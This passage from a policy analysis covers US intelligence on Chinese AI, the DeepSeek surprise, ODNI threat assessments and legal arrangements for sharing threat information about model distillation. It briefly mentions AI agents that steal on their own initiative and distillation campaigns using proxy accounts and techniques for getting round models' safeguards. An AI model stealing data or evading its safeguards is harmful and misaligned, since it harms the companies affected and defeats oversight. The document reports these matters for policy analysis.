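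- Analysts of Chinese technology across the agencies would get all the raw intercepts and human-source reports on these targets, and outside AI specialists would help them under contract. They would warn leaders when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk, when buyers were getting round chip controls, or when a developer was breaking its safety commitments.
- The same three agencies would help American AI companies to catch spies, and to mislead them, including AI agents that steal on their own initiative.

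IFP wants the White House to order all this in a new classified memorandum, so it evidently does not think existing instructions are enough.

Putting people who intercept communications, case officers and counterintelligence officers in one place makes sense for a target this small. An intercept might reveal that a research lead is unhappy, a case officer could arrange an approach, and the FBI might know that the same person has a former colleague in California. Whether to open the raw reports to many analysts is harder to judge. It would help with the shortage of people able to interpret them, but raw reports from human sources can identify the source, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. When only a dozen people in the world could have known a fact, even a carefully edited report may reveal who supplied it. IFP does not discuss this risk. Giving contractors access adds to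 it, since Snowden was a contractor.

### Whether better spying would make anyone safer

The case for more secret collection grows stronger as open evidence weakens. IFP notes that OpenAI published the architecture, training method and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, while American companies now disclose very little. It also warns that if a company automates its own research, the gap between the models it uses internally and those it sells could widen. Chinese developers still publish a good deal. If they held back their best models, as Beijing may soon require for the most sensitive ones, secret collection would be the most likely way to find out how good those models were. For now, CAISI's tests of released models are better evidence of capability than anything the agencies have published from secret sources, so the case for more secret collection is mainly about preparing for the next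 few years.

The main objection to spying on laboratories is that it may alarm the other side and speed up the race. The ministry's response to Ellis gives this objection some support. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying it has "ample means" to respond, including the Counter-Espionage Law, which could make life harder for foreign firms and researchers in China. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) noted that the dispute raised tensions ahead of a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders. The United States reacts similarly. Defense One (2026) reported that at a House hearing in July 2026, after discussion of foreign espionage, one speaker called for much more aggressive enforcement against chip smuggling "to stop China from trying to catch up".

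But angry statements are not evidence that either side sped up its AI work because of spying, and both had strong reasons to hurry anyway. Secret collection has also calmed rivals. Satellite photographs ended American fears of a missile gap in 1961, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites, because neither would have trusted an arms treaty without them.

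The method of spying probably matters more than the amount. A company that discovers a hacker in its network may not know whether the intruder meant to read test results or corrupt a training run. Satellites don't create this doubt because they cannot damage what they photograph. Governments that want reassurance without provocation should therefore prefer imagery, supply-chain records and human sources to cyber access, even though cyber access might reveal the most about an unreleased model.

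This problem is especially serious for a proposal that depends on sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state aggressively sought sole control of the most advanced AI, its rivals would disable the project through covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would deter the attempt, as fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy. Their list of measures begins with espionage, since a state has to notice a dangerous project before it can stop it.

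The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here, because a state that retaliates against a nuclear strike knows the strike has happened. Under the AI scheme, a state would have to act beforehand, based on a judgment about what a competitor's computers were doing. A mistake could mean attacking a data centre used only to answer customers' questions.

Public evidence does not show that the agencies have the visibility this would require. Outsiders often cannot tell what a data centre's chips are doing, and IFP treats monitoring without the other state's cooperation as a capability the agencies still need to develop. A breakthrough in training methods would be even harder to detect, because it might show up only in the work of a few dozen people.

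China may know more about American AI laboratories than the United States knows about Chinese ones. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a European agency's estimate that about 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state, although many of them presumably watch China's own citizens. President Trump, however, told Fox News, "I think we spy better than they do," as Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reported in December 2026, after hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system for analysing open sources. He may know of unpublished successes. But deterrence depends on what Beijing believes Washington can see, and in July 2025 the CIA's deputy director said publicly that the agencies had not watched targets such as Chinese laboratories well enough.

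## The agencies' published judgments and the DeepSeek surprise

Congress requires the Director of National Intelligence to report each year on worldwide threats. ODNI publishes an unclassified version, so outsiders can read some of the agencies' conclusions, though not the secret intelligence they collect. The 2024 edition came out almost a year before DeepSeek startled Washington, and the 2025 edition came out two months after. Together they roughly show what the agencies were prepared to say publicly about Chinese AI before and after.

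### What ODNI wrote in 2024, 2025 and 2026

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024), which used information available up to 22 January of that year, described Chinese firms as world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. In its passages on technology, it mentioned Chinese generative AI only in connection with drug discovery.

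ODNI's 2025 edition used information up to 18 March, eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1. ODNI now wrote that China was "experiencing a boom in generative AI", with many new models, and "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It also judged that the Chinese army probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks", a phrase it did not explain. The sentence about voice and image recognition reappeared word for word. The China chapter did not name DeepSeek or any other AI developer.

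ODNI's 2026 edition has a section on AI near the front, but only two sentences there assess Chinese AI directly. In one, ODNI called China "the most capable competitor" and repeated the 2030 goal. In the other, it credited China with driving the use of AI at scale, at home and abroad, through its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. ODNI did not name a company or a model in that section, or estimate how far behind China was. It did not mention distillation either, although OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese developers of it a few weeks before the cut-off date of 14 March. Like Gabbard in her spoken version, ODNI gave no likelihood or level of confidence for its written ranking of China.

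### Claims that readers can check

A few of the claims in the three editions are specific enough to compare with other evidence:

| Claim | Edition | What a check shows |
|---|---|---|
| China will make 40% of the world's 28-nanometre chips by 2025 | 2024 | Roughly right. A year later, ODNI gave China 39.3% of global capacity for chips of that size and larger |
| Chinese firms lead the world in image recognition | 2024, 2025 | Well supported for faces. Chinese companies have ranked near the top of US government tests for years |
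| China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 | 2025, 2026 | True, and public since 2017 |
| The Chinese army probably plans to use language models for deception | 2025 | Outsiders can't check it, because it has no unit, date or scale |
| China is the most capable competitor | 2026 | True on any major ranking of models, but it gives no distance |

The forecast about 28-nanometre chips, an older type used in cars and household appliances, is the most useful of these because it included a number and a date. The forecast was about output, but the later figure measures factory capacity, so the match is only approximate. ODNI also predicted in 2024 and 2025 that China would "face challenges" in making advanced 7-nanometre chips well and in large numbers, a forecast that could hardly be wrong because every chipmaker faces challenges.

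"Almost certainly" is an odd phrase here because China's State Council published the strategy. Analysts may have meant that they were nearly sure of their inference that the plan was aimed at the United States, but readers can't tell which part of the sentence the phrase covers. "Most capable competitor" is clear but uninformative, since nobody had seriously proposed another country. An official deciding on export licences would want to know the size of the gap, which CAISI estimated for DeepSeek's V4 that spring.

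Some of the vagueness is deliberate. ODNI offers policymakers more detail in a classified setting, and the public version covers threats from fentanyl to Arctic shipping. A weak paragraph there is therefore poor evidence of weak analysis, but it also means the public can't use these documents to judge the analysis.

The Pentagon also publishes its judgments in an annual report on China's military, but the information is about a year old when it appears. The December 2025 edition described Beijing's 2024 investments, including AI for unmanned systems and for surveillance and reconnaissance (DefenseScoop, 2025). That delay is longer than most estimates of China's lag in AI, which are between four and eight months.

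Critics of the 2026 assessment mostly complained about omissions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that AI was far more prominent than in the 2024 and 2025 editions, but found no meaningful mention of AI's use in election interference and disinformation, which officials had discussed at length in 2024. The article linked the omission to the Trump administration's wider retreat from countering false information.

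Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, approved of the section on AI and quantum computing. They thought the agencies had hedged on specific cyber operations already under way and on the most likely crisis over Taiwan. The AI section is open to a similar objection, that the agencies identified the right subject but avoided the details.

The most concrete AI example Gabbard gave the Senate was a data extortion case from August 2025. Defense One described the operation as China-run, but the published text of her remarks, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), attributes it only to "cyber actors". The details match a case Anthropic disclosed that month and attributed to a criminal.

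### How the surprise unfolded

The first signs of DeepSeek's rise appeared in the Chinese press, including the founder's interviews with Waves. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, says that Chinese media published admiring profiles in 2023 that described DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI and its new offices in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. It also notes that SemiAnalysis, the consultancy that also tracks data centres, had written several times about DeepSeek's abilities. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at a price so low that Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies cut their own prices.

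OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI later said her team had spoken beforehand to senior US officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Energy Department. The team told them that OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

That autumn, US military personnel began downloading DeepSeek's code to their workstations. Pentagon security teams weren't concerned, because they hadn't noticed the connection to China, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Star as *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025). The Cipher Brief piece treats this as evidence that national security staff were trying the chatbot in autumn 2024 because they knew how capable it was. But in Bloomberg's account, the staff downloaded an earlier release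 of the code that autumn and used the chatbot only in January.

On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online for anyone to try. The company said the model matched o1's preview on two mathematics tests. V3 followed on 26 December, with the technical report that contained the $5.576 million figure. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office.

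Investors reacted a week later. On 27 January Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Fortune (2025) called it the worst single-day loss on record, and US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in total. The next day the White House press secretary said the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). By then Pentagon staff had been using the chatbot on Chinese servers for at least two days, and that evening the department began to block it. Thousands of other staff kept using DeepSeek's models through Ask Sage, an approved platform that does not send data to China.

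The phrase "caught off guard" does not describe all the public statements about DeepSeek. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Fortune, 2025), Meyer inferred the administration's surprise from its behaviour. Mulligan described a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its competitors and the government. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, was more doubtful than shocked, asking, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" (*China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

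### Four explanations

One explanation is that the agencies never gathered the information. All the public material could be downloaded, but that doesn't mean anyone in government had collected it. The best evidence for this explanation is the Pentagon's failure to recognise a Chinese developer's code on its own machines. But the people who missed it were defending networks, and a China analyst at the CIA could have known the company well.

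The Cipher Brief piece argues that the signs were visible to anyone who knew where to look. It cites an office of 1,950 square metres and Hangzhou's "computing vouchers", worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. I find these clues weak because they would not have singled out DeepSeek. An office of that size holds perhaps 200 people, and plenty of Chinese companies had one.

Suppose 300 Chinese companies were building models in 2024, and five of them would matter a year later. If those five and 60 others all had ambitious founders, new offices and subsidies, an analyst who flagged every such company would have been right about only one in 13. The models were much better clues. V2's prices and the November preview set DeepSeek apart, and both were public at least two months before the market fell.

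The agencies may instead have had the information and misjudged it. Officials had heard OpenAI's estimate, which implied that a competitor would match o1 between January and March 2025. R1 appeared within that range, four months and eight days after the o1 preview. Mulligan said that OpenAI did not expect a Chinese laboratory to get there first. If officials shared that assumption, they were right about the timing but wrong about which company it would be. ODNI's 2024 description of Chinese AI as mainly cameras and voice recognition also fits a misjudgment, since it would not have led readers to expect the next reasoning model from China.

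Analysts may also have written a good warning that no senior official read, though nothing public shows that such a warning existed. R1 came out on the day of a presidential handover, when many of the officials who had heard OpenAI's estimate were presumably leaving. But according to the Cipher Brief piece, senior people from both administrations said they were surprised, so the handover can't be the whole explanation.

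The last explanation is that people exaggerated what had changed, and the public evidence for it is strong. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run. V3 had been available for 32 days, and R1 for seven, before investors panicked. R1 trailed o1 by about four months, which was at the short end of the usual range. Nvidia's shares reached a new record by June 2025. But the reaction had some basis, because DeepSeek had given away a reasoning model while American companies charged for theirs, and its app became the most downloaded in more than 120 countries.

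Exaggeration explains most of the public drama, and misjudgment is the best explanation of why officials were surprised. The two also fit together, because an ordinary four-month lag looks like a sudden leap to someone who thinks that all the close competitors are American. Different documents would be needed to confirm each account:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agencies did not collect the information | Collection priorities for 2023 and 2024 that left out Chinese AI laboratories |
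| They collected it but misjudged it | A finished assessment from late 2024 that ignored DeepSeek or put it far behind |
| They judged it correctly but nobody read it | An assessment that named DeepSeek, with a record of who received it |
| The reaction exaggerated the change | Benchmark scores, prices and release dates, which are already public |

Everything in the first three rows remains classified. US agencies must normally declassify records after 25 years, so documents from late 2024 are due for declassification at the end of 2049, though many intelligence records qualify for exemptions. The congressional intelligence committees could ask for them now, and might also learn something about DeepSeek itself. The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025) could still report only conflicting claims about the company. Some people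 said it had no outside investors, and others said the state controlled it.

### The Soviet computer scare

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025) uses the phrase as its title. A closer Soviet parallel dates from 1962, and historians have the documents on it.

In the early 1960s the CIA set up a branch to study Soviet cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. In the Soviet Union the word also covered computing and automated economic planning. The Communist Party had endorsed cybernetics in its 1961 programme, and Soviet scientists were proposing a national computer network to manage the economy. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes this history in *InterNyet* (2008).

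In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, drew on the CIA's reports in an internal memo. He warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have a radically new production technology, with whole industries controlled by self-teaching computers. He concluded that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

The Soviet Union never built the network. Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, promoted it for years, but the ministries that would have had to share data did not want to lose control of it. In 1970, the year Schlesinger had named in his warning, the Politburo approved only a much reduced version. The ministries built separate systems that mostly could not exchange data. By then Soviet planners had also decided to copy IBM's computers instead of designing their own.

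The CIA was right about what Soviet scientists and the Party wanted. The mistake was to treat that ambition as a forecast, and the error may have grown between the analysts' reports and a White House memo written to alarm its reader. DeepSeek, by contrast, did better than people expected. It was a small private company with no prominent place in a state plan, so analysts who mainly followed state plans would have underestimated it in 2024, though the same approach would have led them to overestimate Moscow in 1962.

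Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to be careful with Beijing's 2030 goal, which appears in both the 2025 and 2026 assessments. Model tests and chip counts are better evidence than the goal itself of whether Beijing will succeed.

### Proposed remedies, and what became of them

Complaints about the agencies' grasp of Chinese technology predated 2025. Almost four years before R1, Warner and other senators told intelligence chiefs to pay more attention to the subject, according to Roll Call's *Senators press spy agencies to focus on China's technological advances* (2021). In April 2024, Usher and colleagues argued that industry and private institutions now had the advantage over governments in innovation, and that the agencies had to adapt.

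After R1, the Cipher Brief piece proposed two changes to improve analysis. First, the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI body that writes the most authoritative joint assessments, would regularly assess which technologies would matter most and compare the countries developing them. It would brief Congress and the public every year, alongside the threat assessment. Second, ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, which Casey Blackburn had led, would become a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center that would write analysis from all types of intelligence, plan collection and deal with private companies.

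But in August 2025 Gabbard announced that ODNI would shrink by more than 40 per cent. The plan closed the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote *Global Trends*, a long-range forecast published every four years. ODNI accused the group of political bias. The group had the most experience of the kind of work the Cipher Brief piece recommended doing more of.

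No Techno-Economic Intelligence Center has appeared. It is less clear what happened to the smaller office, because ODNI's public account of the cuts focused on larger centres, such as those for foreign influence and cyber threats. The individual agencies, CAISI and the White House group that Clayton leads now share responsibility for following foreign AI.

There are reasonable arguments for the cuts. ODNI does little collection of its own, and critics in both parties have long thought that it duplicates other agencies' work. A China specialist may be more useful at the CIA, close to the raw reporting, than in a coordinating office. But AI assessments have to draw together chip counts, model tests, intercepts and company records, and coordinating offices exist to combine material from different agencies.

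Congress's first response focused more on competing than on assessing. Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2025), said after a briefing in July 2025 that winning the AI race depended on "out-computing our adversary". He called for strong export controls, partly to slow DeepSeek, and for enough computing power to let the agencies use AI widely. More computing power could help analysts read Chinese documents faster, but it would not correct an assumption about which country's laboratory would catch up first.

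An annual assessment might also have been too slow to help, since OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek's preview and R1 all came out within 19 weeks. It would take less work for analysts to make short forecasts that can be scored later. In October 2024 they could have written, "A Chinese developer will probably match o1 by the end of March 2025." That forecast has an event and a date, and "probably" means a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent. One forecast proves little, but after 50 of them Congress could see whether events that analysts called probable had happened between 55 and 80 per cent of the time. The forecasts could stay classified as long as the committees saw the scores.

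### Rehearsing a Chinese crash programme

Intelligence about AI may matter most when officials have only days to act on it. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has run exercises to see how such decisions might go. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, in which participants act as the president's advisers and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

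First they receive intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. That is nearly four times what Alibaba planned to invest in AI over three years. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

Participants had to judge technical claims from both sides. The Chinese deadline was believable only if AGI was achievable in a year, and the American company based its request for help on its own definition of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead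 for an understanding with China.

The exercises can't show how real officials would behave, because the participants had nothing to lose. They also began after the hardest part of the agencies' job, since participants were given reports of the Party's decision. In 1962, by contrast, the reports described a real ambition that came to little, and in 2024 there may have been no report at all. A Chinese breakthrough might come from a company that had never received a state order, in which case there would be no decision in Beijing to discover.

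Participants did agree that the government should be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a durable advantage. Five months later, ODNI wrote in its 2026 assessment that leadership in AI "provides the U.S. with first-mover advantage". It gave no likelihood or confidence level for this judgment and did not say how long the advantage would last.

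## Sharing between governments and AI companies, and among the companies

An AI company can see who is collecting its models' answers, and an intelligence agency may know who ordered the collection. Each needs the other's information, and in 2026 the White House and Congress have both tried to increase sharing. The obstacles are mostly long-standing. Agencies protect their sources, companies fear lawsuits and embarrassment, and competitors are wary of talking to each other.

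### From an agency to a company

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a manager at a Chinese developer tells a reseller in Singapore to open 5,000 accounts with an American AI company. An analyst writes a classified report. Before anyone can warn the company, the agency has to prepare a version that doesn't reveal the intercept. Intelligence reports often have a "tear line" for this purpose. The text below the line has a lower classification, or none, so officials can detach it and pass it on. In this case, that text might name the reseller but leave out the manager and the date.

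The agency that collected the information normally has to approve the wording, and the safest wording is usually the least useful. A company would learn nothing new from "Foreign actors are using resellers." Naming the reseller would help, but if the company closed all 5,000 accounts the next morning, the developer might work out that someone was reading its messages.

A company can get the fuller version if some of its staff have security clearances. Those staff can't repeat it to colleagues without clearances, who may include the engineers able to act on it, and many AI researchers can't normally get a clearance because they are foreign citizens. A one-time read-in is quicker. Officials brief someone on a single classified matter without requiring the usual full clearance, once that person has signed a promise not to disclose it.

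The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in August 2026 that faster clearances or one-time read-ins for leading AI vendors and researchers would "dramatically enhance" the country's ability to counter foreign threats. It had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in how the agencies work with AI firms on the risk of spying. It therefore told the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, and the FBI's counterintelligence division to write a joint strategy for briefing firms and hearing from them. It set no deadline.

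Former officials had made a similar complaint to the House Intelligence Committee in July. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because resources went to counterterrorism after 2001. The White House has told agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one in its recent orders on quantum technology. Nobody has published a count of the briefings AI companies receive, so the size of the gap is unknown.

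Publishing a warning avoids the problem of clearances, and the September advisory on distillation reached every American developer at once. It also reached the six accused companies, so the agencies had to leave out anything they didn't want those companies to know.

### From a company to an agency

Now suppose the company finds the 5,000 accounts itself. Its records contain names, payment details, network addresses and the text of requests, some from innocent customers of the same reseller. If it gives these records to the government, customers might sue, regulators might use the records against the company, and a competitor might try to get them through a freedom-of-information request.

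Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA) to reduce these risks. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment of commercial information, protection for lawyers' privileged advice, and priority over conflicting state laws. Companies usually send warnings through the Department of Homeland Security, which can pass them to other agencies automatically. A company that goes straight to the NSA keeps most of the protections but generally not the Act's immunity from lawsuits.

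Before sharing anything, the company must remove whatever it knows to be personal information not directly related to a threat, as Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late?* explains. Lawyers have called this one of the hardest duties under the Act. It would be harder still for an AI company, because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' plans. But the duty covers only what the company knows when it shares the data, so a company that hands over a million conversations without reading them may have to remove very little.

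The Act covers hacking more clearly than distillation. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which describe attacks on computer systems, and its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A developer that opens thousands of accounts under false names has arguably defeated a security control, but one that buys an ordinary subscription and trains a model on the answers has probably only broken the terms. The company's lawyers would have to guess how a court would classify the 5,000 accounts.

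There is little evidence of what the Act has achieved. Biometric Update reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that seven lead agencies had carried out its requirements and that the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing. This finding gives little indication of how much was shared. The homeland security department's inspector general found in 2024 that the volume of warnings passing through the automated system had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

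Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies on such matters, credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who got into American telecoms networks. That response led to warnings to 80 other countries. It is hard to know how much of this companies would have done without the Act.

Legal protection also doesn't give companies a reason to admit a breach. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology. The New York Times reported a year later that the company had told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That may well have been right, but the FBI is better placed to check for foreign ties.

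### A law that keeps running out

The 2015 Act had a ten-year term and expired on 30 September 2025. A government shutdown began the next day, and the Act stayed lapsed for about six weeks. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*, a short extension then kept it in force until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, which was retroactive to the original expiry date and lasts until 30 September 2026.

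The Act did not lapse again at that deadline. The Senate voted 90 to 6 on 8 August for a temporary spending bill that extended it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*, and the House agreed in September. The Act now runs to 11 December 2026.

A longer renewal has wide support but no clear way through Congress. Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that section, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But the Senate's July vote to start debate on its own version of the bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. In November Senator Tim Kaine expected the defence bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the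 same time" (Defense Daily's *Kaine*), which would tie the Act to a dispute over the military budget. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has also held up a separate renewal over free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

The lapses do not seem to have stopped much sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged that the 2025 lapse had a limited effect. This is weak evidence against the industry's warnings, because companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew the law retroactively, as it did. A company deciding whether to build a permanent system for sharing account records would be more cautious, because the law it would rely on has had four expiry dates in fifteen months.

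### Warnings between competitors

A distiller blocked by one AI company can move to another, as DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly did. The first company to spot a distiller's network of accounts could therefore save its competitors weeks of work by describing it to them.

AI companies can share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that exchanges about distillation remained limited because the companies weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

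American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If OpenAI sent Anthropic a list of suspicious network addresses and the wording of some repeated prompts, a court would probably see no harm in it. The Just Security article reaches the same conclusion. Its author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the government for clearer guidance. But the companies would be certain only after a lawsuit, and a private plaintiff who wins can claim three times its losses.

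US cybersecurity policy offers a precedent for removing that doubt. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement gave the agencies' view but did not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Congress then wrote an antitrust exemption into the 2015 Act.

Even if courts accept that distillation is a cybersecurity threat, the exemption doesn't cover everything companies might do together about it, because the Act does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or organise boycotts. A list of suspect accounts can look like a customer list, and so can an agreement among three companies to cut off the same reseller look like a boycott. The companies would face less legal risk if each described what it had seen and then decided alone what to do.

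Just Security proposes repeating the steps of 2014 and 2015 for AI. The two agencies would first publish guidance that covers defending against distillation, and Congress would then exempt exchanges about a specific list of AI security risks. The guidance would cost almost nothing and could come quickly. Publishing it first is better than waiting for the law, given how Congress has handled the 2015 Act.

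### NSTM-4 and the Model Theft Act

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of government departments a memorandum on distillation, known as NSTM-4. It described campaigns that used networks of proxy accounts and techniques for getting round models' safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Kratsios committed the administration to four things:

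- telling American AI companies about foreign attempts at industrial-scale distillation, including the methods and the actors
- helping the companies to coordinate with each other
- developing good practice for detecting and stopping distillation
- exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable

The September advisory partly met the first commitment by naming six companies and describing their methods. The second is harder for the White House to meet alone. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that the administration would promote wider sharing among American developers, but a memorandum can't exempt companies from antitrust law. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that the memo also needed specific accountability measures and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced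 chips.

Congress had begun its own response a week earlier, on 15 April according to The Next Web, when members of the House introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days from enactment to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The executive branch would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress 30 days later, and update the report every year for three years.

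The bill would also create a voluntary, confidential way for model owners to give the government information. Commerce Department officials and their counterparts in other agencies would vote on whether to add the attackers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The president could choose to freeze their assets.

Just Security notes that the report would have to cover the role of distillation in each developer's work. A legal duty to examine each company separately would improve on the September advisory. Industry groups worry about the sanctions because American cloud companies would have to screen their customers for links to anyone on the list, and because many American firms have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

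The Foreign Affairs Committee's bill may become part of the defence bill and would then depend on the same stalled negotiations as the 2015 Act.

### The NSA pilot

Section 701 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would give the NSA a more regular way to warn companies. It would direct the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to start a three-year pilot programme within 180 days of enactment. The center could share intelligence with companies individually or in groups. It would have to write procedures for removing sensitive details, including the use of tear lines, classified annexes and cleared company staff.

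The committee's summary describes the participants as frontier AI developers, but the bill requires them to develop, deploy or operate AI models or the infrastructure behind them, and to provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. This excludes leading developers without government contracts but could include a small supplier of AI software to the army. A company that gave up its defence work on principle would also stop receiving warnings. The bill also requires each participant to be "a United States citizen", a term that normally applies to people, though the drafters presumably meant American companies.

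The types of threat include hacking, sabotage, tampering with training data, foreign use of American models for propaganda or weapons design, and the extraction of a model's abilities to improve a foreign one. The last describes distillation, so the pilot would avoid the doubt about terms of service that surrounds the 2015 Act.

Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or reduce malicious foreign activity. If the NSA told OpenAI how DeepSeek was collecting answers from OpenAI's models, OpenAI could block the accounts involved but could not use the information to plan a competing product. This limit would help the agencies follow the existing rule against collecting trade secrets for American companies' commercial benefit, although it would be hard to prove what had influenced a product decision.

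A participant could pass the intelligence only to other participants and to members of the Intelligence Community, unless the NSA allowed wider sharing. CISA and CAISI are not part of the Intelligence Community. A developer that learned of a threat to its model weights could therefore need the NSA's permission before discussing it with CAISI, the government office that tests its models.

Information that companies share with the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and sharing it would not forfeit trade-secret protection. But section 701 contains no antitrust exemption and no immunity from lawsuits, a serious omission for a programme that would bring competitors together to discuss threats. The companies might still rely on the 2015 Act for some exchanges, if it is in force.

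Neither the Senate's intelligence bill nor the House's seems to have gone beyond committee approval. If section 701 became law in January 2027, the pilot would have to start by July 2027, and the NSA's report on whether it worked would be due by about April 2030.

### The arrangements side by side

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Companies in a sector use an ISAC to exchange warnings with each other and with government, and banks have had one since 1999. The homeland security department was to lead the AI-ISAC, working with CAISI and the White House cyber office, and to spread warnings about AI security across critical industries such as power and finance.

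It is not clear that the AI-ISAC ever opened. When industry associations wrote to House leaders about AI and cybersecurity in July 2026, they wanted to protect a different new body, the Treasury's Gold Eagle, which brings companies and agencies together to find and repair software flaws. Federal News Network reported that the associations said Gold Eagle depended on the 2015 Act's protections. An AI-ISAC would probably depend on them as well.

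| Arrangement | Who takes part | What flows | What protects the sharer | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisories | Anyone can read them | General methods, names of the accused | Agencies leave out their sources | September's reached every developer, with errors in its dates |
| FBI and counterintelligence briefings | Firms the agencies choose | Warnings about spies and hackers, firms' own reports | Depends on what the firm shares and how | The Senate committee heard repeatedly of a gap |
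| Clearances and one-time read-ins | Named employees | Classified detail | Criminal penalties for leaks | No public figures |
| AI-ISAC | AI companies and critical industries, as proposed | Warnings about AI security | Probably the 2015 Act | No sign that it is operating |
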